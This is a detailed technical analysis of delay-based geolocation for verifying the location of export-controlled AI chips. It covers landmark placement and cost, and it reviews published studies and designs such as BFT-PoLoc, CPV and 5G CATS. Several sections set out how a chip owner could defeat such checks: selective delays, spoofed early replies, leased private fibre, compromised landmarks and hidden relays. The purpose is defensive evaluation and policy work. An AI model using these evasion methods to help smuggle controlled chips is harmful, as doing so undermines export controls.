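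All the measurements in the table come from simulations or ordinary network replies. A chip that has to sign its reply will take longer.

### Why a median error says little about a border

With a median error of 60 km, half the servers were off by more than that, some by much more. Kohls and Diaz also gave each server a confidence score, based on how many of its measured times were plausible for the claimed positions. About two-thirds of the servers passed, with a median error of 55 km. The median error among the rest was 256 km, so about one server in six was more than 256 km from where VerLoc placed it.

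IAPS' later proposal does not mention this difference. It cites the same study as showing accuracy "within a 100km radius" in Europe and says Sheng and colleagues achieved similar precision in the United States. But more than half the devices in the US test had an uncertainty above 100 km, even with 450 landmarks.

Such errors can place a server from a small country on the wrong side of a border, even when the server isn't set up to deceive. In the VerLoc simulation, the program named the correct country for 92% of servers on average, but it placed servers in the Netherlands in Belgium 21% of the time and servers in Slovakia in Hungary 18% of the time.

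For export control, the verifier needs to know how the method performs at each site it will accept, rather than on average over all sites, because a smuggler can choose where to put the chips and which permitted site to declare, and will prefer a place where the circles are wide. According to IAPS, the best algorithms in the literature achieve a median error below 10 km where landmarks are very dense, but the verifier can't use that median to predict the error at a particular data centre with one poor connection.

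### When is a site covered?

IAPS proposed a rule for placing landmarks. A site is covered if the nearest restricted territory is farther away than the distance bound an honest chip can achieve there. If an honest chip can get its bound down to 500 km and the nearest restricted border is 800 km away, the verifier can clear the chip. If the border is 300 km away, the verifier can't rule out that the chip is across it, so honest and dishonest owners will both fail the check.

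IAPS measures from the site to the nearest restricted territory, but the circle is centred on the landmark, so the distance should be measured from there. The two distances are the same when the landmark is next to the chip. If the landmark is between the chip and the border, a site can satisfy IAPS's rule without being covered.

With no turnaround time subtracted, IAPS' time limit is 2D/v, where D is the distance from the landmark. The table gives this limit for three landmarks.

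| Landmark in | Nearest restricted territory considered | Distance | Longest round trip at vacuum speed | Longest round trip at glass speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | China | over 7,000 km | 47 ms | 70 ms |
| Hsinchu, Taiwan | Islands of Fujian province, China | about 130 km | 0.87 ms | 1.3 ms |
| Gdansk, Poland | Kaliningrad region, Russia | about 65 km | 0.43 ms | 0.65 ms |

Sydney is an easy case, and a landmark there could also cover Melbourne, about 710 km away. A straight fiber-optic cable between the two cities would give a round trip of about 7 ms. Even if the real connection took four times as long, the distance bound, calculated at the speed of light in a vacuum, would be about 4,300 km, far short of China. The chip could take another 18 ms to produce its signature and still pass.

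IAPS gives Gdansk as an example of a hard case, about 100 km from Kaliningrad. The Russian border is closer than Kaliningrad city, so a landmark in Gdansk would need a reply within 0.43 ms to rule out the whole Kaliningrad region, assuming signals can travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. The fastest reply in Alpay and Alpay's B200 test took 0.79 ms. That would be too slow even if signals could travel only at the speed of light in glass, and the reply didn't include a signature.

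Moving the landmark away from the border doesn't help. Szczecin, in western Poland, is about 290 km from Gdansk and 350 km from the Russian border. To exclude Russia at vacuum speed, a reply from Gdansk would have to reach a landmark in Szczecin within 2.3 ms, but light needs 2.9 ms for the round trip even in a perfectly straight glass cable. Each extra kilometre from the border raises the largest distance bound that still excludes Russia by one kilometre, but it raises the measured bound by at least one and a half, because the honest signal travels through glass while the verifier has to allow for one travelling at vacuum speed. If the verifier could assume glass speed instead, the Szczecin landmark could work in principle, with about 0.6 ms left for detours, equipment and the chip itself.

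Hsinchu, the centre of Taiwan's chip industry, is a slightly easier case than Gdansk. A reply as fast as the B200's would rule out the Chinese islands with less than 0.1 ms to spare if signals are assumed to travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, and with about half a millisecond to spare at the speed of light in glass. Which speed to assume would depend on whether anyone could build a faster route across the Taiwan Strait.

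IAPS names Taiwan and South Korea as places that need especially dense coverage. For facilities too close to a border, it suggests adding satellite positioning with authenticated signals, such as those from Europe's Galileo system. The owner would have to install an antenna, which would make the check more intrusive. An inspector could also visit. There may be few enough data centres within a hundred kilometres of a restricted border to make this practical.

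### How many landmarks, and at what cost?

IAPS' 2024 report estimated that at most several dozen landmarks would be enough worldwide. North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, which are mostly far from restricted countries, would need only a few each. In East Asia, parts of Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe, each landmark would cover a single metropolitan area or subregion.

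The report estimated that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, but called these figures "extremely tentative". At those rates, a network of 50 landmark servers would cost $75,000 to $150,000 to set up and $100,000 to $325,000 a year to run.

Later estimates are much higher, both in the number of landmarks and in the price of each. According to Transformer, IAPS estimates 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, which gives the same yearly total as Avellar and Grunewald's estimate. AI Frontiers likewise reports that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy around the world. Renting existing servers, as Transformer suggests, might lower the cost, and an early demonstration with Nvidia chips ran on Google's cloud.

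Several dozen landmarks may be enough to show that a chip in Brazil or Australia is not in China, but even 500 are too few to give a tight bound everywhere. Sheng and colleagues had 450 landmarks for the United States alone, which has about 6% of the world's land, and the uncertainty was still above 100 km for more than half the devices. A global network of the same size would have to concentrate its landmarks around the data centres that hold controlled chips, particularly those near restricted borders.

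The best site in a city depends on the city's network. IAPS recommends a data centre with direct connections to the chip owners' internet providers, and advises against sites that reach them through a cloud company's private backbone, which can add delay. A verifier can measure the delays from several sites before choosing one. It should check each site's coverage using both the speed of light in glass and the speed in vacuum, because a site that covers a city at one speed may not cover it at the other.

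### A landmark in every data centre?

A regional landmark can serve hundreds of sites, and the verifier can replace or add one without asking any chip owner, but the route to each chip is longer and less predictable. This extra delay hardly matters for a data centre 1,000 km from any restricted territory. Light in a vacuum would take 6.7 ms to travel from a landmark in the data centre's metropolitan area to the restricted territory and back, more than eight times the ordinary round trip between the B200 and its nearest landmark.

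A landmark inside the data centre removes nearly all the travel time. IAPS thought that many landmarks close to the chips might allow verification at the level of a single data centre, but expected costs to rise significantly. The cost relative to the value of the chips depends on the size of the cluster. A dedicated landmark costs $25,000 a year. If each chip is worth $37,500, as the smuggled chips in the Russian case were, the annual cost is less than 0.1% of the value of a thousand chips, but about 8% of the value of the chips in an eight-chip server.

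A more serious difficulty is that the owner controls the building and could more easily tamper with or move a landmark inside it. The verifier would need a way to confirm that the landmark had not moved.

Even a landmark in the next rack can't reduce the distance bound to zero, because the chip needs time to sign. If signing takes 1 ms and the verifier can't subtract any of that, the bound at vacuum light speed is 150 km. That is good enough for Tokyo or Kuala Lumpur. In Gdansk, the chip would have to finish signing in 0.43 ms, or the verifier would need solid evidence that no chip of that type can reply in less than about 0.6 ms, so that it could subtract that much from the measured time.

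## What can someone who controls the network or a landmark do to the result?

A chip's owner controls its internet connection and can delay the chip's replies or send them by another route. An internet provider can do the same to any traffic that crosses its equipment. Someone who breaks into a landmark can change the times it reports. How much each can achieve depends on whether the verifier relies on a location estimate or a distance bound.

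### Adding the same delay to every reply

An attacker who delays every reply by 4 ms adds 600 km to every distance bound, if the bounds assume that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. The circles around the landmarks grow, and so does the area where they overlap, which is where the chip could be. IAPS gives the example of a chip in Kaliningrad that is supposed to be in Gdansk, about 100 km away. A little extra delay makes the overlap cover both cities.

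If the verifier accepts a chip whenever the declared site lies inside the overlap, it will accept a chip from anywhere in the world that replies slowly enough. That test is too weak for export control. According to IAPS, some earlier researchers did not count such slow replies as an attack, because they only asked whether the declared site was possible.

The hard time limit described earlier prevents anyone from using added delay to make a chip inside a restricted country appear to be outside it. A hostile internet provider could still slow the connection to make a permitted chip fail the check.

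The claim that a chip has not moved is easier to fake. If the chip moves closer to the landmark, adding a little delay restores the old round-trip time. If it moves farther away, added delay helps only if the owner was already delaying replies when the verifier recorded the first ones, and can now shorten that delay. A test of this claim should therefore include a chip whose replies were deliberately delayed from the start.

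### Delaying some landmarks more than others

The owner can move a location estimate in a chosen direction by using a different delay for each landmark. For example, suppose the owner has declared a site 600 km east of the chip's real location, and three landmarks on a flat map measure the delay. The first is 300 km west of the chip, the second is 800 km south, and the third is 500 km to the southeast (300 km east and 400 km south). As in the earlier example, signals on this network typically cover 50 km per millisecond of round-trip time.

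| Landmark | Distance to chip | Distance to declared site | Honest round trip | Round trip with added delay | Bound at vacuum speed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 300 km | 900 km | 6 ms | 18 ms | 900 km, then 2,700 km |
| South | 800 km | 1,000 km | 16 ms | 20 ms | 2,400 km, then 3,000 km |
| Southeast | 500 km | 500 km | 10 ms | 10 ms | 1,500 km, then 1,500 km |

The verifier converts the delayed times into distances of 900, 1,000 and 500 km. Circles with these radii meet at one point, the declared site, so a best-fit program would place the chip there with zero fitting error. But added delay can't make any of the three distance bounds smaller, so the chip is always inside all three circles.

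This example favors the owner because the declared site is no closer to any landmark than the chip is. A declared site 100 km from the southeast landmark would require a reply in 2 ms, but the chip needs 10 ms.

In *Dude, where's that IP?* (2010), Gill, Ganjali and colleagues measured how much this limits an attacker. They simulated constraint-based geolocation, which puts the target in the middle of the overlapping circles, using delays between 50 computers on PlanetLab, a research network. Each computer in turn was the target, and the other 49 were landmarks. They tried 50 false locations for each target, for 2,500 attempts in total. The attacker knew where the landmarks were but could only add delay.

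When an attacker tried to fake a location in North America, the estimate landed a median of 1,143 km from that location, or 671 km if the attacker also knew how the landmarks converted delay into distance. This error grew by about 700 metres for each kilometre of the attempted move without that knowledge, and by 400 metres with it. Direction was easier to control, and even without that knowledge, 74% of attempts moved the estimate in a direction within 45 degrees of the intended one. Three of the targets were in Canada, and the attacker made them appear to be in the United States 65% of the time without knowing the conversion and 89% of the time when knowing it.

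Added delay also enlarges the overlap, which can help the verifier detect it. Gill and colleagues tried rejecting every result with an overlap above one million square kilometres. The less informed attacker passed this check 36% of the time overall, but 74% of the time when the attempted move was under 1,000 km. The better informed attacker passed only 17% of the time, because a more accurate forgery needed more delay.

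IAPS uses the 74% figure to argue that the deception would stay hidden only if the chip were within several hundred kilometres of its declared site. The figure includes every attempt that passed the size check, even if the estimate landed far from its target, so it overstates how often a short move succeeds. Even so, several hundred kilometres is enough to cross many borders.

An attacker who can only add delay cannot make a target outside the landmarks' region appear to be inside it, because that would require faster replies to all the landmarks. Gill and colleagues therefore recommend placing landmarks inside the region that the verifier wants to protect. For AI chips, that region is the permitted countries where owners say their chips are.

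### Replies that seem to arrive early

Gill and colleagues assumed that nobody could make a reply look faster than it was. *Accurate Manipulation of Delay-based Internet Geolocation* (Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot, 2017) showed that this was false for ordinary ping tools, which didn't check whether the other side had altered the recorded sending time or answered a predictable message before receiving it. Either method could make the measured round-trip time shorter than the real one.

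One study modelled 51 attackers and 122 landmarks, using recorded delays between PlanetLab computers around the world. Each attacker tried 50 false locations, for 2,550 attempts in all, and half of the attempted moves were longer than about 7,600 km. Against constraint-based geolocation, the median attempt landed 1,100 km from the intended location. More than 50 attempts landed within 100 km of it, including one that moved the apparent location by 15,092 km.

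On the same data, an attacker who could only add delay, like the one in the 2010 study, missed by a median of 6,300 km. This figure is not comparable with the earlier 1,143 km because the moves were much longer than those within North America. A more realistic assumption about internet speeds reduced the miss to 3,800 km, and the ability to make replies look early reduced it further to 1,100 km.

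The size check did badly too. With a limit of two million square kilometres, it rejected 8% of honest computers and accepted 71% of the forgeries.

To prevent this, Abdou and colleagues recommended that landmarks keep the sending time in their own memory and put unpredictable data into every message. In later systems, Kohls and Diaz include a fresh random number that the other computer has to copy into its reply, and Sheng and colleagues have both sides sign the exchange. The signed challenge proposed for AI chips gives the same protection, because no one can produce a valid signature on an unpredictable number before that number reaches the device key.

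Signing messages takes away the attacker's most effective tool, but the attacker can still delay replies. In the 2017 experiment, attackers who could only add delay still got under the two-million limit in 42% of attempts when they used the 2010 method. A system that decides by location estimate therefore remains open to forgery even if every message is signed.

### What private fibre can and cannot do

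An owner can also shorten the real round-trip time by leasing dark fibre. This avoids the detours and queues of the public internet, but light still takes time to travel through the glass.

A calibrated circle can fail badly when someone controls the network. In one of Sheng and colleagues' plots, no server that replied in 30 ms was more than about 1,500 km away. Suppose a chip sits at the far end of 2,800 km of straight private cable and needs 2 ms to sign, so it also replies in 30 ms. A verifier using the plot would place it within 1,500 km, which is wrong by 1,300 km. The bound based on the speed of light in glass is 3,000 km, which is still correct.

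The effect of faster replies on the location estimate depends on where the landmarks are. If they surround the chip evenly, faster replies only make the verifier more certain of the true location, according to IAPS. If most are on one side, the estimate shifts towards them and the verifier becomes more confident in a wrong answer. IAPS found no published calculation of how large the shift could be, because researchers have mostly assumed that attackers would not have lines fast enough to do this.

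Price is unlikely to stop a serious smuggler. IAPS estimates that rent would be $100 to $1,500 per mile per month, or $7,800 to $117,000 a month between Kaliningrad and Gdansk. It calls these estimates rough, but even the upper figure comes to $1.4 million a year, while the chips in a thousand-chip cluster are worth more than $37 million.

The verifier might not notice the private line. Kohls and Diaz's confidence score falls when signals seem to travel faster than two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, but ordinary private fibre stays just within that limit. IAPS suggests tracing the traffic's route and asking internet exchanges for help. However, Gill and colleagues found that methods that use route information did worse against a capable attacker than those that use delay alone, because an owner with a large network can present routers and links that don't exist. With three or more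 entry points in different places, such an owner could in theory make a target appear anywhere.

A distance bound needs no such detective work, because it already assumes a straight and empty cable.

### A landmark that reports false times

So far we have assumed that the landmarks are honest. But a landmark is an ordinary server, and an attacker who controls one can report any delay. The chip's signature doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can report a false delay for a genuine reply.

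IAPS describes an experiment by Jiang and colleagues (2021) in which falsifying a third of the landmarks moved the location estimate by about 700 km, even though the design used secure hardware to authenticate messages between target and landmark. A third is a large share, and a few false reports have less effect on an estimate that averages over many landmarks.

Distance bounds are more fragile in this respect, because one false landmark can produce a circle small enough to exclude a whole country. The chip in Shanghai has a round trip to Osaka of about 48 ms. If an attacker controls the Osaka landmark and reports 6 ms, the bound at vacuum speed is 900 km. The nearest part of China is 960 km from Osaka, so the verifier clears the chip. A falsely long time only widens a circle, which may cause an honest chip to fail.

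IAPS recommends keeping the landmark servers in locked cages and giving them software that can only run the check. It also warns that landmarks within reach of an adversary's agents are vulnerable to physical as well as remote attacks. This is a reason not to put landmarks in China, even though they would give more precise locations there.

### How many false landmarks can BFT-PoLoc tolerate?

BFT-PoLoc, the blockchain system by Sheng and colleagues, assumes from the start that some landmarks lie. ("BFT" stands for "Byzantine Fortified Trigonometry"; in computer science, a Byzantine participant is one that may behave in any way at all.) The verifier first chooses a fraction β of landmarks that might be false. It then works outwards from the declared location:

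1. For each direction θ, it calculates how far from the declared location the target could be according to each landmark. If landmark i is at distance aᵢ from the declared location, and its timing puts the target at most dᵢ away, the answer is

   Rᵢ(θ) = √(dᵢ² − aᵢ² sin²φ) − aᵢ cos φ

   where φ is the angle between θ and the line from the landmark through the declared location.
2. With n landmarks, it discards the βn smallest answers in that direction, since a false landmark would help a cheat by reporting too short a distance.
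3. It takes the smallest remaining answer in each direction, and then the largest of these over all directions. This is the uncertainty.

The verifier keeps every place on the map that lies inside at least a fraction 1 − β of the circles. With ten landmarks and β = 0.3, a place must lie inside at least seven circles.

Sheng and colleagues prove that the target's distance from its declared location can't exceed the uncertainty if fewer than βn of the landmarks are false and no honest landmark underestimates the distance. Private fibre can make an honest landmark underestimate the distance, because the system uses calibrated distances. A verifier could keep the discarding step but replace the calibrated distances with bounds based on the speed of light in a vacuum.

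The first condition is harder to guarantee than it looks, because the system consults only landmarks within 2,000 km of the declared location and assumes that the false ones are scattered at random. A smuggler would target landmarks near that location. In a network of 500 landmarks, with 20 in range and β = 10%, the verifier discards two answers, so three false landmarks in range could defeat it, although they make up less than 1% of the network.

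Tolerating false landmarks also makes the check less accurate. The smallest circle is often the most informative, and discarding it may remove the only evidence that clears an honest chip. Sheng and colleagues simulated 450 landmarks with 2%, 5% and 10% of them false, and found that fewer targets passed as the share rose. They report that the system withstands 2% false landmarks with a 12% error rate in classifying dishonest targets. This figure is hard to interpret because they describe excluding the highest values in the test, whereas the proof requires excluding the lowest.

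Their test of false claims is clearer. They took 206 devices in Mexico, Canada, Puerto Rico and Cuba and claimed that each was in the United States, with all landmarks honest. Every one had an uncertainty above 1,000 km, so rejecting anything above that limit caught all of them, but it also rejected the 5% of honest devices mentioned earlier. Raising the limit to 1,500 km reduced the honest rejections to 2% but let through a tenth of the false claims. None of the devices had a private line, so the test did not measure the false acceptance rate for an owner who has one.

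### Client Presence Verification

*Internet Location Verification*, a doctoral thesis (Abdou, 2015), combines the early-reply attack with a proposed defence, Client Presence Verification. *CPV* (Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot) describes the defence in more detail. It checks whether a computer is inside a triangle formed by three landmarks around its declared location, but doesn't calculate where the computer is.

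The landmarks synchronise their clocks and pass signed timestamps to one another through the computer. They use these to work out the one-way delay between the computer and each landmark, keeping the faster direction. Treating delays as lengths, the check compares the large triangle formed by the three landmarks with the three smaller triangles formed by the computer and each pair of landmarks. The smaller areas add up to the large area if the computer is inside the large triangle, and to more if it is outside. The check passes if, in enough repetitions, the sum exceeds the large area by no more than a set tolerance.

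Suppose the landmarks are 10 ms apart and the computer is in the middle, 5.8 ms from each. The large triangle has an area of about 43, and so do the three small ones together. If the owner adds 2 ms to each delay, the sum of the small areas rises to about 89 and the computer fails the check. Very uneven delays could flatten a small triangle and reduce its area. The system therefore also rejects sets of delays that can't form triangles, and any computer that seems farther from a landmark than the other landmarks are.

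*Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (Abdou and van Oorschot, 2019) summarises a test with 80 PlanetLab computers in North America and 34 triangles. With 600 repetitions, the false acceptance rate was 1.0% and the false rejection rate was 2.0%, excluding computers inside the triangle but close to one of its sides. With ten repetitions, these rates roughly doubled. When the true location was more than 200 km from the claimed one, the system rejected 1,749 of 1,803 claims (97%).

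The test shows that the geometry works on ordinary connections. The computers outside the triangle claimed a false location, but none had a faster line, which the method can't handle. In the example above, a chip outside the triangle would pass if private fibre brought its delays down to 5.8 ms. The method also needs three trustworthy landmarks around each site, with no part of the triangle crossing into forbidden territory. That is awkward for a data centre on a coast or near a border, which is likely to be close to one side of the triangle.

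### Keeping the landmarks secret

Selective delay requires the owner to know roughly where each landmark is, so the verifier could keep the positions secret or choose different landmarks for each check. In the 2017 experiment, attackers missed their target location by a median of 700 km when they could measure their own delays to the landmarks and 1,100 km when they could not, so withholding information makes forgery harder.

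Landmark positions are hard to keep secret because the challenges arrive through the chip owner's network and each carries a return address. Choosing landmarks at random is a stronger defense. Kohls and Diaz derive each server's set of landmarks from a public random value that nobody can predict at the time the servers register, so an attacker can't arrange to be measured by its own landmarks. An AI chip verifier could do something similar with the landmarks near a site, if there are enough of them. A distance bound doesn't require secret positions, because knowing them doesn't help a reply arrive sooner.

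### The rule to expect from a secure system

An evaluator should expect a system that clears chips by distance bounds and uses location estimates only as leads for investigators. The verifier decides how many false landmarks, k, it wants to withstand. It clears a chip only if, for every place p in the restricted country, at least k + 1 landmarks have received a correctly signed reply too soon for the chip to be at p:

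150 km/ms × (RTTᵢ − t) < distance from landmark i to p

As before, t is the turnaround time that the verifier can justify subtracting. Any other result means "not cleared", regardless of the estimate. Under this rule, neither added delay (uniform or selective), nor a private line of any kind, nor false times from k landmarks can turn a failure into a pass.

The rule requires more landmarks near restricted borders. If k = 0, a chip in Tokyo can be cleared by one fast reply to a landmark in the city. If k = 1, it also needs a fast enough reply to a second landmark. The Osaka landmark can't serve as the second, because the Tokyo chip fails the test there when the verifier assumes signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, unless the verifier can subtract enough turnaround time. The verifier would have to add another landmark near Tokyo, preferably in a different building under a different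 operator, so that one break-in can't compromise both.

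## How long a relay can hide in the timing tolerance?

A relay returns the real chip's signature, so only the extra delay can reveal it. But honest replies are sometimes late too, and a verifier that accepted only replies as fast as the fastest on record would reject nearly every honest chip. The verifier therefore has to allow more time, which a relay can also use.

### From tolerance to distance

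Let T be the acceptance limit, meaning the longest round trip the verifier accepts, and let Tmin be the fastest honest reply from the approved site. The timing tolerance is T − Tmin. Suppose the owner moves the chip elsewhere and leaves equipment at the approved site that forwards each challenge over a cable of length d. The signal crosses the cable twice, which adds 2d/v to the round trip. If everything else goes as quickly as in the fastest honest round, the verifier accepts the reply when

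Tmin + 2d/v ≤ T

The longest relay that passes, called the hidden relay distance, is therefore

d = v × (T − Tmin) / 2

In an invented example, the fastest honest reply takes 2 ms and the verifier accepts any reply within 6 ms. The tolerance is therefore 4 ms, enough to hide a 400 km relay over ordinary glass fibre.

The tolerance can be much smaller when the two devices are close together. *simTPM* (2019), a design for a security module in mobile phones, uses timing to check that the module is communicating with the phone it belongs to. The fastest honest reply took 563 microseconds and the limit was 721. That leaves 158 microseconds, enough for a round trip over about 16 km of glass fibre, and *simTPM* acknowledges that a relay attack is still feasible.

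### A relay that starts beside the landmark

The 400 km figure assumes that the challenge first travels to the approved site. An owner who controls the network may be able to receive it at an entry point beside the landmark and send it straight to the chip. The relay can then also use the 2 ms that an honest reply needs.

| Where the relay starts | Longest relay in glass fibre | Longest relay at vacuum speed |
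|---|---|---|
| At the approved site | 400 km | 600 km |
| Beside the landmark | 600 km | 900 km |

The figures in the second row are the ordinary distance bounds for a 6 ms reply, with nothing subtracted for turnaround time. They are measured from the landmark, so the chip could be farther than that from its approved site. If the site is 200 km east of the landmark and the chip is 600 km west of it, the two are 800 km apart, twice the hidden relay distance.

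A certificate should state the 900 km figure, minus 150 km for each millisecond of turnaround that the verifier can justify subtracting. This figure holds regardless of where the relay starts or what it is made of. The hidden relay distance is more useful to engineers, because it shows how much they could gain by making the timing of honest replies more regular.

The hidden relay distance can also be too low if the owner interferes when the verifier first measures honest replies. Suppose the owner secretly delays all of them by 3 ms. The fastest reply appears to take 5 ms instead of 2, so the verifier sets its limit at 9 ms instead of 6. The tolerance is still 4 ms, so the formula still gives 400 km. But once the owner removes the delay, a relay has 7 ms to use and can be 700 km long. The distance bound does change, rising from 900 to 1,350 km.

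The verifier can instead start from the greatest distance it will permit, as with the hard time limit described earlier. *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026) gives the same formula for distance-bounding protocols, which protect contactless cards and car keys against relays. Brands and Chaum introduced these protocols in 1994. An allowance longer than the chip's fastest turnaround again leaves time for a relay, while a shorter one makes some honest chips fail.

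### The cost of a tighter limit

Verifiers often set the time limit at a percentile of honest reply times. A limit at the 99.9th percentile rejects one honest reply in a thousand.

Suppose that in the invented example, 99.9% of honest replies arrive within 6 ms and 90% within 2.8 ms. Lowering the limit from 6 to 2.8 ms shortens the hidden relay distance from 400 to 80 km, but the verifier then rejects a tenth of honest replies instead of a thousandth.

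The false rejection rate a verifier can tolerate depends on what happens after a failed check. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that suspicious results could trigger a video or on-site inspection. If the verifier checks 100,000 honest chips once a day, a false rejection rate of 0.1% produces 100 false alarms a day. A rate of 10% produces 10,000, which is more than any inspectorate could follow up.

### One fast reply in three

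The verifier can use the tighter limit and still avoid most false alarms by sending each chip several challenges. Suppose it sends three and accepts the chip if at least one reply arrives within 2.8 ms. An honest chip then fails only if all three replies are late. If each reply has a 10% chance of being late, independently of the others, the chance of failure is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. A single challenge with a 6 ms limit has the same false rejection rate, but it could hide a relay 400 km long instead of 80 km.

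With more challenges, the verifier can set the limit even lower. With ten, it could set the limit at the median honest reply time, which half of honest replies exceed, and still reject only about 0.1% of honest chips.

The owner of a displaced chip also gets the extra chances. They help relays shorter than 80 km, but even the fastest reply from a longer relay arrives too late. A 50 km relay adds 0.5 ms, so its reply passes if the rest of the round trip takes no more than 2.3 ms. If one honest reply in five is that fast, the relay passes a single round 20% of the time and the best-of-three check 49%.

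The verifier can catch more of these short relays by requiring several fast replies. *simTPM* does this by passing a device if a set fraction of its replies meet a time limit, which about 83% of honest replies met. In the invented example, the verifier could send ten challenges and require at least six replies within 2.8 ms. An honest chip would then fail about 0.16% of the time, and the 50 km relay would pass 0.6% of the time.

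This works only if relayed replies vary as much as honest ones. An owner who makes the route's delay more consistent could get nearly every reply close to the minimum, and the 50 km relay would then almost always pass. Such an owner can still hide a relay of up to 80 km.

All these calculations assume that late replies are independent of each other, but congestion makes them cluster. Suppose 10% of honest replies are late overall, and a tenth of those come from periods when the connection is so busy that every reply is late. A chip checked during such a period fails however many challenges it gets. The false rejection rate for three challenges in quick succession is then about 1.1%, eleven times the intended rate.

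Spreading the challenges over time helps because a busy period is less likely to cover them all. IAPS suggests comparing results over hours or days before flagging a chip, which would spread out the challenges but also delay the discovery of a diverted chip.

### The 5G CATS simulation

If honest chips' reply times vary less, the tolerance can be smaller without rejecting more of those chips. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) tries to achieve this with a mobile network. It proposes putting a 5G radio and the circuits that authenticate the AI chip's replies in the same package as the chip, so that the host computer has no part in the timed exchange. A licensed carrier, never the chip's owner, would run a private 5G cell at each approved data centre.

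The simulation compares two ways of configuring the cell. Default 5G, which most public cells use, is tuned for large amounts of data and lets devices send only once every 10 ms. The 5G CATS configuration uses a low-latency service that lets them send every 1.25 ms. The simulation ran 1,000 rounds in each of 20 cells for each configuration, with the acceptance limit set at the 99.9th percentile. The landmark was beside the core of the 5G network.

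| | Default 5G | 5G CATS |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest honest reply | 17.11 ms | 3.11 ms |
| Median honest reply | 40.25 ms | 3.92 ms |
| Acceptance limit | 56.40 ms | 5.72 ms |
| Timing tolerance | 39.28 ms | 2.60 ms |
| Estimated hidden relay distance in glass fibre | 3,928 km | 260 km |
| Relay length from which every round failed | 2,000 km | 300 km |

The default 5G tolerance depends heavily on the two fastest of 20,000 replies. It falls to 29.15 ms when measured from the first percentile instead, but the 5G CATS tolerance measured the same way is 2.51 ms, still less than a tenth as large.

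To simulate a relay, Rajaraman and colleagues added the delay of a fibre cable between the chip and its cell and repeated the 20,000 rounds for each cable length. With 5G CATS, the verifier rejected 1% of rounds at 50 km, 27% at 150 km and 99% at 250 km. The estimate of 260 km was therefore quite accurate, though a relay at 150 km would still pass a single round almost three-quarters of the time.

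These are lengths of glass fibre. At vacuum speed, the tolerance of 2.60 ms would hide 390 km.

The estimates also assume that every reply passes through the approved cell. Without that assumption, a reply within 5.72 ms shows only that the chip is less than about 860 km from the landmark. 5G CATS is meant to enforce the route by comparing the cell named in the chip's reply with the carrier's own records, but the simulation did not include this check.

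### When waiting absorbs the relay's delay

On default 5G, a 750 km relay added less than 1 ms to the median round trip, although the signal spent 7.5 ms in the extra fibre. A 1,000 km relay added 5.6 ms, compared with 10 ms spent in the fibre.

The extra time a relay takes comes out of the reply's wait for the next sending slot, so a relayed reply can reach the radio later and still leave in the same slot. The verifier rejected only 0.4% of rounds with a 1,000 km relay, no more than a few times the rate for honest chips, and 51% with a 1,500 km relay.

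Scheduling also explains why the formula was so inaccurate here. It gave a limit of almost 4,000 km, but every round failed at 2,000 km and beyond. The formula simply adds the relay delay to the fastest honest reply time, whereas on default 5G the total depends on which slot the reply gets.

A similar effect could occur in any system that holds replies and releases them at fixed intervals, even without a mobile network. If the interval is 10 ms, a relay over up to 1,000 km of glass fibre can sometimes add no visible delay. An evaluator therefore has to add real delay and measure the result, because they can't tell from the spread of honest replies alone how much delay the system absorbs.

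### Counting misses over many rounds

A limit at the 99.9th percentile still rejects one honest round in a thousand, which is a serious problem if a single failure disables the chip. Rajaraman and colleagues applied this single-failure rule to their recorded rounds. Within 1,000 rounds, it permanently locked 9 of 20 honest chips on default 5G and 11 of 20 on 5G CATS. If failures were independent and occurred once in a thousand rounds, the rule would lock about 13 of 20 chips on average.

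They propose replacing the permanent lock with a lease, a signed permission to keep computing for a limited time. Each successful round brings a new lease. If the chip misses a round, it has to stop when its current lease expires, but it can resume after its next successful round. In the replay, no honest chip stopped for more than one round.

Leases alone would rarely interrupt a short relay, because it also passes most rounds. So the verifier also counts misses and flags a chip that has nine or more in its last 1,000 rounds. An honest chip should have about one. If its misses are independent, the chance of nine or more is about one in a million.

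This is a sequential test, which the verifier updates after every round and can end as soon as the evidence is sufficient. None of the 20 honest chips had more than four misses, so the test flagged none of them. It flagged 14 of the 20 chips behind a 50 km relay. Chips at that distance missed 0.95% of their rounds, just above the threshold of nine in a thousand (0.9%), and longer runs would have caught more. At 100 km the test flagged all 20, after a median of 374 rounds. At 300 km and beyond, it needed at most nine rounds, the fewest in which nine misses can occur.

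Counting misses therefore detected relays well within the estimated hidden distance of 260 km. The time needed depends on how often the verifier checks. At one round a minute, 374 rounds take a little over six hours, but at one a day they take more than a year. The chip can keep computing for most of that time.

Like the best-of-three calculation, the one-in-a-million figure holds only if delays are independent from round to round. A single busy period that delayed nine rounds in a row would get an honest chip flagged. The simulated cells carried no other traffic, so the simulation could not measure how often this would happen. Twenty runs are also far too few to confirm such a low rate, as Rajaraman and colleagues acknowledge.

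### Comparison with PowerCATS

5G CATS builds on an earlier design by some of the same people, PowerCATS, which times signals sent over the power line. PowerCATS also has a lock on the chip, but a failed check erases the key that the chip needs to restart.

The PowerCATS team calculated its delays from a formula that leaves out queueing, and did not publish a distribution of honest reply times that could be used to work out how far away a relay could be without being detected. Rajaraman and colleagues therefore compared how far a chip could be from the landmark while the verifier could still reject an ideal attacker 3,000 km away. Signals to and from this attacker travel at the speed of light with no other delay, so the round trip takes 20 ms and the acceptance limit must be below that.

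A 5G CATS chip could be up to 1,410 km from the landmark. The published PowerCATS curves allow between 291 and 619 km, and default 5G fails at any distance because its limit is already 56.40 ms. The comparison suggests that the low-latency radio link is the better choice, but it compares simulated delays with calculated ones, and neither design has been measured on a working chip.

### From simulated cells to a data centre

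Each simulated cell served one chip, 300 metres from the base station and in direct view of it. In a real data centre, thousands of chips could share a cell, with metal racks in the way. Rajaraman and colleagues expect these conditions to lengthen the round trip. But their simulator also lacked two features of low-latency 5G that should shorten it. One would let the chip reply without first requesting permission to send. That request exchange took 2.27 ms of a 3.65 ms median in a short trace. The researchers do not claim their figures are an upper or lower limit for a real cell.

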